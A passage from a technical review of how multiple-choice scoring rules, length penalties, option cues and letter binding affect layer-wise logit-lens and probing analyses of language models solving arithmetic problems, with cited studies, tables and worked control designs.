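Zhu and colleagues made a direct comparison on 1,000 arithmetic problems with seven options each, so guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. Their hybrid format kept the letters in the prompt but scored the full text of each option.

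| Model | Sum | Per-token mean | Prior-corrected | Hybrid, sum | Lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 15.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.7 | 19.7 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.3 | 81.9 | 84.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 86.1 |

A score of 2.7 per cent is far worse than guessing, so something made the Gemma models favour wrong options. Length is a plausible cause. A sample problem asks for 7741 times 3149 and includes "house" and "Banana" among the wrong options. The correct answer, 24376409, takes eight tokens if each digit is a separate token, whereas "house" probably takes one. The length penalty may have been small for the Qwen models because they predicted the digits confidently, and eight tokens with probabilities near 1 barely lower an option's score.

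Length cannot fully explain Gemma's low scores, because the per-token mean raised them only slightly above chance. The same models reached 65 per cent in the lettered format, though they could also rule out "house" there without calculating. A researcher who used only the whole-answer format would conclude that Gemma could not do these sums, while the lettered format alone would show a much smaller difference between the families.

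### Conclusions that change with the scoring

Scoring choices can change which model appears to be better. Qian and colleagues evaluated six Norwegian models of two billion parameters that differed only in their training text. One setup used the whole-answer format, unnormalised sums and accuracy. The other used the lettered format, character normalisation and the probability of the correct label. The two setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite. Without ties, this means that they ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under one setup and last under the other.

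The setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged results across tasks, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the answer format alone. Character normalisation probably contributed little, since it cannot change the order of one-letter labels.

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how quantization affects accuracy under different scoring methods, using the same models and questions for each. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Their test set, HaluEval, has 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one made-up answer. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, quantizing to 4 bits appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 percentage points under the per-token mean. Under the sum, the change was 0.8 points and not statistically significant. In the lettered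 format, accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the correct answer was always listed first, and by 7.3 points when averaged over both orders.

The disagreement also appeared in other models. Across the eight models and four datasets tested, quantization produced ten significant changes in accuracy under the per-token mean. Only one was also significant in the same direction under both the sum and the prior-corrected score. Abbas and colleagues recommend reporting several normalisations and treating an effect as established only when the normalisations agree. They also recommend saving every option's raw score so that others can apply a different rule. All their models had fewer than two billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

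Their explanation is also useful for comparing layers. They divide a measured change into the true change and the change in the instrument's error. A constant error can hide part of a real effect, but only an error that changes with the condition can create a false one. A scoring rule's bias towards short options could therefore make the curve rise by itself if the bias weakened with depth, but not if it were equal at every layer.

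### Scoring whole answers at an intermediate layer

In the lettered format, a single forward pass gives the scores of all the options at every layer, because all the labels compete for the same next position. The whole-answer format needs a separate pass for each option:

1. Append the option to the prompt and run the model once.
2. For each token of the option, take the layer-l residual vector at the position just before it.
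3. Apply the lens to that vector, convert the logits to log-probabilities, and record the one for the option token.
4. Add up the recorded values, and normalise the total if required.

If the tokeniser splits 156 into digits, the score for "1" comes from the last position of the prompt, the score for "5" from the position of "1", and the score for "6" from the position of "5". Scoring four options takes four forward passes, and the prior-corrected score takes another four with the problem left out of the prompt.

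The scores for later digits come from vectors that already contain part of the option. At the position of "5", the model has been given "15" and has to predict only the last digit. This needs only multiplication and subtraction of the quantities' last digits. A whole-answer score at layer l combines readings from positions where different amounts of the answer have been supplied, so it does not show that the model had the complete number at layer l before any of it was written.

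### A length penalty that shrinks with depth

The effect of length on the summed score can change greatly from layer to layer. Take a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an early layer at which the lens gives every token the same probability. Each token then costs

log 128,000 ≈ 11.8 nats

where a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm. A one-token option scores −11.8 and a three-token option −35.3. The longer option trails by about 23.5 nats, whatever the problem is and whichever option is correct. The ratio of their probabilities is more than ten billion to one.

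As the distribution sharpens, plausible tokens become more probable and the gap between short and long options narrows. Suppose the options are "17", which is one token, and the correct answer, "no real solutions", which is three. Suppose also that a later layer reflects only which answers are common in textbooks. It gives "17" a log-probability of −6.0 and the three words −3.5, −0.8 and −0.2, a total of −4.5. The phrase has moved from far behind to first place without any use of the equation.

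Over a whole dataset, a shrinking length penalty could produce an accuracy curve that looks like reasoning. If the correct options are often longer than the wrong ones, the curve starts below chance and rises as the penalty shrinks. If they are often shorter, the curve starts above chance and may fall. If length is unrelated to correctness, the curve can stay flat while the top option changes on many individual problems.

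Normalising removes the penalty in the uniform case, where the per-token mean is −11.8 for both options and both prior-corrected scores are exactly zero. At the later layer, however, the mean favours the longer option because "real solutions" is easy to predict after "no". The phrase's mean is −1.5, and its lead over "17" grows from 1.5 nats to 4.5. A rule with no length bias at one layer can therefore have a substantial one at another. The safest remedy is to choose options that the studied model's tokeniser splits into the same number of tokens, although their later tokens can still differ in predictability.

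This example assumes a near-uniform distribution, which real early layers do not necessarily produce. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the ten most frequent tokens dominated the lens's top predictions in early layers, and that later layers overturned many of these predictions. The lens may therefore assign high probability to the wrong tokens, which can make the penalty larger. If ten common tokens hold 99 per cent of the probability and the rest is spread evenly, every other token lowers an option's score by about 16.4 nats, and the three-token option trails by 32.7. An option containing one of the ten common tokens would gain a large advantage for that reason alone.

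No published work appears to measure how the length penalty on summed scores changes with depth. The closest result concerns the lettered format, where length can matter only through the option text in the prompt. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applied the logit lens to the option labels in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text. It compared the label probabilities of a long wrong option and a short correct one. In the early layers, the two were nearly equal or the short option was slightly ahead, and a preference for the long option appeared well before the final layer. In one example, the long option first became more probable at layer 7 and ended with a probability of 0.65, against 0.31 for the correct answer.

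The paper interprets the short option's earlier lead as early evidence for the correct answer. This interpretation seems too strong, since logit-lens readings at such depths are often unreliable. The bias is also in the opposite direction from the one in the summed-score example, so length could distort a lettered curve and a whole-answer curve differently.

DoLa, a method that compares layers, has also had a documented length bias. Its token scores are differences between two layers' log-probabilities, so they can be positive, and when they are, every extra token raises an option's total. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original evaluation had added these scores as if they were log-probabilities. Applying a softmax first did not change LLaMA 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, but it lowered DoLa's result on a second measure, the share of the score that went to correct answers, from 0.64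 to 0.52. The result without DoLa was 0.41, so about half of the apparent gain had come from the way the scores were added.

### How much probability the options hold

A ranking of four options also doesn't show how probable they are. Valid-option mass is the total probability that the model, or the lens at some layer, gives to the listed options. Suppose each option in the pencil problem is a single token. At layer 15, the lens gives 156 a probability of 0.00004 and each of the others 0.00002. At layer 30, it gives 156 a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. In both cases, 156 ranks first and has 40 per cent of the probability assigned to the options, so a layer-wise accuracy curve counts both layers as correct. But at layer 15, 99.99 per cent of the total probability is on other tokens.

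*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competing wordings cannot change which option wins. The total probability of all unlisted strings must be smaller than the gap between the top two options, so that even adding all of it to the second option would not put that option ahead. The condition holds at layer 30 of the example, where the options have all the probability. It fails at layer 15, where the gap is 0.00002 and almost all the probability lies outside the options. A small part of that remainder, on tokens that begin "one hundred and sixty-eight", could reverse the order.

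A ranking can be informative even when the options have low mass. If correct options lead well above chance over many problems, the ranking must draw on information that singles them out, unless the scoring rule produced the lead. But the ranking alone gives little reason to say that the layer represents 156 as the answer, because the lens gives nearly all of its probability to tokens outside the options. Inferring a better ranking from higher mass is also unsafe, as the paper's title indicates, because a model can put more probability on the options as a group without becoming better at choosing among them.

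Researchers can check this by plotting the valid-option mass and the correct option's probability beside the accuracy curve. Qian and colleagues found that the correct answer's probability was far more informative than accuracy for following small models through training, where accuracy doesn't change until the correct option overtakes the others. The advantage was smaller for models of seven to nine billion parameters. If the same holds across layers, the probability may rise gradually where accuracy jumps. The jump shows where the options changed order, but their scores may have started to change many layers earlier.

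## What can be answered without the problem, and how to control for it

Even under a fair scoring rule, the correct option can score highest for reasons unrelated to the calculation. It may stand out from the other options, or match the problem in a way that the model can detect without arithmetic. If such a cue starts to affect the scores at layer 25, accuracy rises there just as it would if the model had finished the calculation.

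### Cues in the options

Question writers often make the wrong options by altering the right one, which can give the answer away. Suppose a writer starts from 156, changes one digit at a time, and offers 156, 166, 256 and 158. The most common digits in the three positions are 1, 5 and 6, so a model could pick 156 without seeing the problem. Exam-writing guides call this a convergence cue.

The relative size of the options can also give the answer away, even when researchers keep the wrong answers close to the correct one, as Chen and colleagues did. If each of three wrong answers is equally likely to fall above or below the correct one, the correct answer is the second smallest of the four 37.5 per cent of the time. Always choosing the second-smallest number would then beat guessing by 12.5 percentage points.

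Carelessly written wrong options are another source of cues. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses language models as judges to look for flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. One of its examples asks for a probability and includes 1.5 as an option, which anyone who knows that probabilities can't exceed 1 can rule out without reading the rest of the question.

Adding more wrong options does not necessarily help. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the exam-question collection MMLU, with extra wrong options written by language models. The judges found implausible wrong options in 17 per cent of its questions, compared with 7 per cent in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the official answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong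 option. These percentages are approximate, since even the best judges agreed with human annotators on writing flaws only about four times in five. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found their clearest jump on MMLU-Pro. Implausible options may have made that jump larger, and duplicate answers may have made it smaller.

A model may also have memorised the question. The same audit searched the web for each item and found 45 per cent of the MMLU questions it checked. Ten models averaged 0.85 on those questions and 0.75 on the rest. The models showed no such advantage on the two mathematical benchmarks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, they scored 0.74 on the items found online and 0.76 on the others. On mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, they scored 0.74 and 0.79. Each comparison uses only 20 to 25 online items, so it cannot rule out a moderate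 effect of memorisation.

### Cues that link an option to the problem

Some cues in the problem can let a model choose the right option without doing the calculation. If a train carries 156 passengers, 12 get off and 12 get on, the final number of passengers is 156, which the model can copy from the text. A rough sense of scale can also be enough when the options are far apart. A test that shows only the options cannot detect these cues, because it removes them along with the problem.

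A benchmark based on the board game Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence of colours from feedback on earlier guesses, may contain a cue of this kind. In *MASTERMINDEVAL*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2025) generated more than 30,000 partly played games in which only one code still fitted the feedback, and ranked candidate codes by their summed log-probability. In one version the wrong options were random codes, and in the other each differed from the correct code by a single symbol. They also asked models to write the code themselves. The results for Qwen-2.5 7B were as follows.

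| Code | Writes the correct code | Chooses it over random codes | Chooses it over one-symbol-different codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols, 4 colours | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 3 symbols, 5 colours | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 4 symbols, 6 colours | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

As the codes got longer, the model became much worse at working them out but much better at picking them from a list. Golde and colleagues suggest that models use statistical regularities learned in pretraining. One such regularity may be overlap with the prompt. The correct code tends to share colours and positions with the earlier guesses, and longer games contain more guesses. Wrong options that differ from it by one symbol would share almost as much, which would explain the fall from 0.70 to 0.57. The paper does not test this explanation or report a run without the feedback.

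The paper's claim that accuracy was consistently higher against random codes is supported by its tables only for the longest codes. With those, all eight models scored 0.03 to 0.13 lower against the closer options than against random ones. With two-symbol codes, seven of the eight scored slightly higher against the closer options. Changing one of two symbols alters half the code, so even the closer options were not very close.

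Close wrong options can also create a new cue. If each one changes a different symbol of the correct code, as with 156 and its altered digits, the most common symbol in each position gives the answer. This would matter in the lettered format, but not if the model scores each code without seeing the others.

### Choices-only baselines

A choices-only baseline is a model's accuracy when it sees the options but not the problem. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports this baseline for 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 subjects). Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, where most questions have four options.

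The models answered both immediately and after written reasoning. Reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the question was present. The immediate answers are more relevant to layer-wise scoring, which examines a single forward pass. On SuperGPQA, the immediate answers of GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R were about as accurate without the question as with it. If accuracy rose across layers for one of these models on SuperGPQA, that would be weak evidence that the model had used the question.

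That study gives no separate figures for mathematics, but the BenchMarker audit does. It asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer from the options alone and to guess the missing question. It counted an item as having a shortcut if the models' majority answer was right but the guessed question did not match the real one. The table includes TruthfulQA for contrast.

| | AQuA | SAT mathematics | TruthfulQA |
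|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the test | 127 | 104 | 409 |
| Correct from the options alone | 22% | 38% | 83% |
| Counted as having a shortcut | 20% | 21% | 6% |
| Accuracy with the question, on items solved from the options alone | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy with the question, on the other items | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

AQuA has five options per question, so 22 per cent is hardly better than guessing. The SAT questions have four, and 38 per cent is about three standard errors above chance. The last two rows also suggest that the cues in the mathematical sets are weak. On TruthfulQA, models did far better on questions that could be answered from the options alone than on the others, but on AQuA and the SAT there was almost no difference between the two groups.

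The audit's shortcut figures include lucky guesses. A model that guessed the question badly and then picked an option at random would still have a shortcut rate of about 20 per cent on AQuA, so a rate near that level does not show that a fifth of AQuA's problems contain usable cues. Other mathematical tests may contain more such cues, particularly those whose wrong options come from a simple program.

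### When a model infers the missing question

A model can succeed without the question by inferring it from the options, rather than by using a superficial trick. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, it can infer that the question probably asks for a renewable resource, and choose trees. Balepur and colleagues examined this in the written reasoning of three models. When a model guessed a question on ARC, the guess matched the real question 83 per cent of the time if the model chose the right option, and 9 per cent if it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 per cent. The researchers argue that inferring the question uses skills that the test is meant to measure, or goes beyond them, so success without the question is not always a flaw.

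They also found superficial choices, such as one model selecting 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined the answer. The reasoning did pass three checks, including one in which another model could usually predict the chosen answer from it. They also could not rule out that models remembered some of the questions, though none of the guessed questions was an exact copy.

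The reply is a reasonable defence of a science benchmark, but it doesn't justify inferring from a score curve that the model calculated the answer. A model given the options 144, 156, 168 and 180 might infer that the question involves multiples of 12, but it can't infer from them whether the shop sold seven boxes or eight. In the BenchMarker audit, human annotators checking the method counted two questions as matching if they tested the same concepts, even if the numbers differed. Even a good guess at the question would therefore raise the correct option's score without using the quantities in the problem.

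Subtracting the choices-only baseline from ordinary accuracy doesn't solve this either. A model that gets 38 per cent right from the options alone and 78 per cent with the problem present could have calculated all of the 78 per cent. The baseline measures how accurate the model can be without the problem, not how often it relies on the options when it has the problem. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote with the question available, and found that superficial cues usually appeared after the model had solved the problem, as a check. One model, for instance, wrote that some of the speeds offered for a turtle were too fast.

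One of their examples asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a kitchen item, such as a gas stove, it chose the bottle. Repairing questions individually requires someone to notice each cue, but in mathematics, changing the numbers in the problem and leaving the options alone can neutralise all the cues in the options at once.

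### A control with matched options

The following control is an illustration, not a published test. It varies the pencil problem in two places. The shop sells 7 or 8 boxes of 24 pencils, and takes back 12 or 24 pencils. The options are always 144, 156, 168 and 180, in that order. The correct answers are:

| | 12 returned | 24 returned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 boxes | 156 | 144 |
| 8 boxes | 180 | 168 |

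Each option is correct in exactly one version. If the options' scores do not depend on the problem, the same option ranks first in all four versions and is correct in one, so accuracy is exactly 25 per cent. This holds for any cue in the options, including how common a number is, its length, its position in the list or its similarity to the others. If two options tie and the tie is broken at random, the expected accuracy is still 25 per cent.

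Now suppose the score depends on the number of boxes but not on the number of returned pencils. The two versions with seven boxes then have the same top option but different correct answers, so that option is correct for at most one of them. The same is true of the two versions with eight boxes, so accuracy over the four versions is at most 50 per cent. The limit is the same for a score that depends only on the number of returned pencils.

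This gives the layer-wise accuracy curve two thresholds. Over many such sets, each with different numbers, accuracy above 25 per cent requires information from the problem, and accuracy above 50 per cent requires both quantities.

It does not follow that a model with 100 per cent accuracy has multiplied anything. Suppose one cue adds a point to 144 and 156 when there are seven boxes, and to 168 and 180 when there are eight. A second cue adds a point to 156 and 180 when the shop takes back 12 pencils, and to 144 and 168 when it takes back 24. The total scores are:

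| Version | 144 | 156 | 168 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 boxes, 24 returned | **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 boxes, 12 returned | 1 | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| 8 boxes, 24 returned | 1 | 0 | **2** | 1 |
| 8 boxes, 12 returned | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |

The correct option scores highest every time, even though each of the two cues uses only one quantity and neither involves multiplication or subtraction. The control rules out regularities in the options, but it cannot rule out a pair of associations like these.

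The problem goes deeper than these two crude cues. Imagine a model that calculates the answer exactly and scores each option by how close it is. With b boxes, r returned pencils and an option o, its score could be

−(o − 24b + r)² = −o² + 48ob − 2or − (24b − r)²

The last term is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the ranking. The first depends only on the option, the second on the option and the boxes, and the third on the option and the returns. A sum of cues that each use at most one quantity from the problem can therefore rank the options in the same order as an exact calculator. The same is true of a plain product of two varying numbers if closeness is measured on a logarithmic scale, since log(bp) = log b + log p.

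Changing the numbers in the problem distinguishes the crude cues from calculation. If the shop sells 9 boxes and takes back 36, 48, 60 or 72 pencils, the correct answers are 180, 168, 156 and 144 respectively, so the same four options can be used each time. The two crude cues do not depend on these quantities. If a model's scores keep tracking the correct answer across many quantities that it is unlikely to have memorised, they meet the definition of calculation used here, even if the model produces them by adding up separate rules of thumb.

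With the original numbers, arithmetic on the last digits is still enough to find the answer. If each box holds 20 pencils and 10 or 20 are returned, the answers become 120, 130, 140 and 150. Each is still correct once, but the last digit no longer helps because it is always 0.

### Option effect, problem effect and interaction

Accuracy can understate what the scores contain, because a strong preference for one option can hide a real response to the problem. To separate the two, write the score of option o in version q as

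s(o, q) = m + a(o) + p(q) + i(o, q)

Here m is the mean of all 16 scores. The option effect a(o) is option o's average over the four versions, minus m. The problem effect p(q) is version q's average over the four options, minus m. The interaction i(o, q) is what remains of a score after subtracting m and both effects, such as an extra rise for 156 when there are seven boxes and 12 returned pencils.

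The following invented log-probabilities show all three. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Version | Correct | 144 | 156 | 168 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 boxes, 24 returned | 144 | **−2.3** | −4.7 | −4.1 | −2.9 |
| 7 boxes, 12 returned | 156 | −4.1 | −4.9 | −5.1 | **−3.9** |
| 8 boxes, 24 returned | 168 | −3.3 | −4.9 | −3.5 | **−3.1** |
| 8 boxes, 12 returned | 180 | −3.9 | −5.5 | −4.9 | **−2.9** |
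| Mean over versions | | −3.4 | −5.0 | −4.4 | −3.2 |

The model gets two versions right, but a cue based on one quantity could do the same. Most of the ranking comes from the option effect, which favours 180 and 144. Subtracting each column's mean removes this effect. The scores in the second row become −0.7, 0.1, −0.7 and −0.7, which puts 156 first. The correct option now leads by 0.8 in every row.

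It is easy to show that only the interaction counts as evidence. In any version, the correct option c exceeds the average option by

a(c) + i(c, q)

The problem effect has canceled out because it raises or lowers all four options equally. The option effect, a(c), also cancels out when averaged over the four versions, because each option is correct once and the four option effects add up to zero. The correct option's average lead is therefore the average of i(c, q), which is 0.6 in the example and would be zero without an interaction. An interaction is necessary but not sufficient evidence of calculation, because a cue that links the number of boxes to certain options also produces one.

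The prior-corrected score instead estimates the option effect by measuring each option's log-probability without the problem. The two corrections would give the same result if these values equalled the column means, but they can differ because removing the problem also changes the context. Suppose a model favours 180 only when the prompt mentions pencils and boxes, and not when the prompt is just "Answer:". Subtracting the column mean would remove that preference, but the prior correction would not. Using the column mean also requires no additional forward passes.

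As with the prior-corrected score, researchers should calculate the means separately at each layer. Subtracting these means removes the normalisation constant and any length penalty shared by all four versions. Plotting the average interaction for the correct option at each layer would then give a curve that the options alone cannot raise.

### Companion controls

Some further checks are useful alongside the matched set, or on existing datasets where nobody can choose the options.

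- *Equal token lengths.* These matter even in a matched set, because a length penalty that varies between versions would not cancel completely.

- *Shuffled problems.* Each set of options keeps its correct answer but appears with the text of an unrelated problem. Accuracy above chance then comes from the options, or from what mathematical problems have in common. Unlike an empty prompt, this keeps the model in its usual context.

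- *Choices-only curves.* The lens is applied at every layer with the problem withheld, and the resulting curve appears beside the ordinary one. If both rise at layer 25, the rise is poor evidence that the model has used the quantities. On a matched set, the choices-only curve must stay at 0.25, since the input is the same in all four versions.

- *A changed relation.* Having the shop sell another 12 pencils instead of taking them back changes the answer but not the numbers, so a score based only on the numbers would still favour 156.

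In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) describe two variations that would suit layer-wise scoring, one of which replaces every token of the question with a mask token and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. This removes the question's content but keeps the prompt's format, which makes choices-only and ordinary curves easier to compare. Song and Park used only the final letter probabilities, from three open models on four benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks was purely mathematical.

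In the other, Song and Park replaced the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities to find faulty questions, reasoning that the right answer should then be obvious. Applied to the pencil problem at each layer, this would show where the readout first distinguishes numbers from cities, which takes no arithmetic. If the curves for 156 against three cities and for 156 against 144, 168 and 180 rise at the same layer, that layer may be where the model starts to prepare an answer of any kind. A later rise against the three numbers would be more informative, because recognising that the answer should be a number cannot explain it.

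## Choosing an answer and naming its letter

The lettered format makes any rise in the curve harder to interpret because it gives the model a second task. In the pencil problem, the model has to find that the answer is 156 and then output "B", the letter next to 156 in the prompt. Matching the chosen answer to its letter is called letter binding. A logit lens that compares only "A", "B", "C" and "D" cannot show the model's choice before binding happens. A jump at layer 25 could therefore mark the end of the calculation, the choice among the options, or only the naming of the letter.

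### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal call the layer of the jump the Hard Decision Layer, and regard it as the point where the model commits to its final answer. They locate it in four steps:

1. For each question, find the option that ranks first at the last layer, the eventual winner.
2. Record the winner's rank among the four options, from 1 to 4, at every layer.
3. Average these ranks over the 100 questions from a dataset.
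4. Choose the layer at which the average rank drops most from the layer before.

This definition doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so accuracy is measured separately. The table shows both measurements for CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions, and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level ones. Each arrow runs from the value before the jump to the value after it.

| Model | Layer of the jump | CommonsenseQA, winner's rank | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | SuperGPQA, winner's rank | SuperGPQA, accuracy |
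|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 0.26 → 0.87 | 2.22 → 1.05 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (SuperGPQA: 23) | 2.54 → 1.52 | 0.24 → 0.63 | 2.11 → 1.58 | 0.29 → 0.41 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (SuperGPQA: 33) | 2.45 → 1.73 | 0.30 → 0.56 | 2.12 → 1.74 | 0.27 → 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 2.08 → 1.50 | 0.27 → 0.33 |

Apart from the two exceptions on SuperGPQA, each model's jump came at the same layer on all four datasets. The researchers also tested Qwen and Llama, on one dataset only, with three and five options instead of four, and the jump stayed at the same layer. Fine-tuning the same two models on each dataset left the layer unchanged in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, Llama's jump on SuperGPQA moved from layer 23 to layer 18, the same layer as on the other three datasets.

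### Does the jump mark a commitment?

The winner is the option ranked first at the final layer, so its average rank must end at exactly 1. If an early layer has no information about the winner, the average there is about 2.5. Any curve that falls from 2.5 to 1 has a steepest step, even if the fall is gradual, so finding one in every model is not evidence of abrupt decisions, though a large step can be. Qwen's step on CommonsenseQA is striking, because the winner's average rank went from an almost uninformative 2.42 to 1.01 in one layer. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's winner moved only from 2.72 to 1.97, less than half of the way to 1.

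The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because two captions in the paper describe them differently. One caption says they are averages over all the layers before the jump and all the layers from the jump onwards, while the other says they are values at the two adjacent layers. If they are averages, they do not show how much accuracy changed within a single layer.

Sampling error also matters. With 100 questions, the standard error is about five percentage points for an accuracy near 0.5 and about seven for the difference between two independent accuracies. Chance cannot explain Qwen's gain of 61 points on CommonsenseQA, but it could explain Mistral's gain of 6 points on SuperGPQA. It could also explain why Llama's and Granite's jumps on SuperGPQA came at other layers, since a random fluctuation at one layer can easily exceed a small step at another.

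The SuperGPQA results are the clearest reason to distinguish committing to an answer from working it out. Qwen's winning option rose to an average rank of 1.05 at layer 25, almost as high as on CommonsenseQA, even though the model was right only 40 per cent of the time.

The fixed position of the jump could mean that the model finishes reasoning at that layer, or that it turns its choice into a letter there. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that the layer is unlikely to store knowledge, since its position would then vary with the dataset, and that it probably has a role specific to multiple-choice questions. If the layer marked the end of reasoning, one might expect the jump to come later for harder questions, whereas a model could turn a choice into a letter at the same depth for any question. This is not decisive, because a model might also finish all the reasoning it can do in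 one pass by a fixed layer.

A preliminary experiment suggests that Qwen may determine its next token around layer 25, whether or not that token answers a question. The researchers applied the lens while Qwen wrote solutions to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and looked at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens. The top token settled around layer 25 in each case, though less distinctly than with multiple-choice questions.

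Changing the labels is a more direct test. On QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts, Qwen scored 0.70 after the jump and 0.72 at the last layer when the options were labeled with letters. With roman numerals, it scored 0.57 after the jump and 0.77 at the last layer. The questions and options were the same and the final accuracy was no lower, but with roman numerals 20 points of that accuracy appeared only after layer 25. A curve that changes this much with the labels must partly measure how readily the model can name its choice. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that removing the later layers could hurt accuracy when the prompt's format changes.

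### A choice before the letter

In the Hard Decision Layer study, the lens was applied only at the position just before the answer letter. A model processes the options at earlier positions, so it could choose one there without the lens showing it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for such an early choice in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes to identify the correct option in 2,365 four-option school science questions from ARC-Easy. They applied one probe at the line break after the last option and others at the tokens of the text that followed, "Answer: (".

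At the line break, the probes could identify the winning option from the middle layers. In the answer text, they did poorly until the later layers, where they improved sharply. These results alone do not show whether the probes were detecting the option's place in the list or its letter, because the second option is always "B" in an ordinary prompt.

To separate an option's place from its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in order, without retraining the probes. In the pencil problem, the options might still be 144, 156, 168, 180, but labeled C, D, A, B. The correct option is still second, but its letter is now D. At the line break, the probe still identified the place in the middle layers but failed to identify the new letter at any layer. Close to the answer, the late-layer probes identified the new letter almost perfectly and no longer identified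 the place.

The early signal supports a two-stage account, in which the model selects an option soon after reading the list and finds its letter later. The signal identifies the option's position, such as "second in the list", rather than its value, such as 156. It therefore shows that the choice can be decoded before the letter can, but not how the model made that choice.

### What the patching shows

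Wong and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether these signals affect the output. They ran the model on an original prompt and on an altered one with a different correct letter, and copied part of a vector from the original run into the altered run. Their measure was

faithfulness = (patched logit − altered logit) / (original logit − altered logit)

where all three logits are for the original prompt's correct letter. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original logit.

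Copying only the part of the vector that the four-way probe reads gave negligible faithfulness at the line break after the options, but faithfulness above 1 at the opening bracket just before the answer. The early signal is decodable, but changing it at that one position did not change the letter. The model may not use this signal, or it may hold the same information at other positions that the patch left unchanged.

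A second experiment used a simpler probe to judge whether each option was correct from the line break directly after it. The altered prompt swapped either the letters or the contents of the correct option and another one. Suppose the original prompt labels 144 "A" and 156 "B", and the altered prompt labels 156 "A" and 144 "B". Matching by content copies the signal from 156 in the original prompt to 156 in the altered one, while matching by letter copies it to 144, which is now "B". The table gives the faithfulness of each patch.

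| What was copied | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's signal, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe's signal, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole vector, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole vector, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

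Wong and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the probe's signal is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the signal only marks each option as right or wrong. The number 156 is correct in both prompts, so copying its signal from one prompt to the same number in the other should change almost nothing. Matching by letter instead gives 144 the signal of a correct option and 156 that of a wrong one, and the output shifts accordingly. If so, the experiment is good evidence that later layers use a correctness signal attached to each option, but not that the signal contains a letter.

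The third row suggests that the whole vector after each option already contains that option's letter. With the letters swapped, copying Llama's vectors between options with the same content completely restored the original letter. The letter that appears late therefore seems to be the winning option's.

The researchers also used a colour-copying task, with prompts such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" They caution that an apparent difference between correct and incorrect options may only reflect which colour appeared in the question, so they trained their probes on ARC-Easy. The probe for individual options then ranked the correct colour first every time in Llama's layers 12 to 27, but the task is so easy that we can infer little from this about harder choices.

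### Why a correct-answer feature is not enough

A signal like this is sometimes called a correct-answer feature, meaning a direction in the residual stream that indicates, at the end of an option, whether that option is correct. If this were the whole mechanism, the model would only have to find the option with the highest value along that direction and output its letter.

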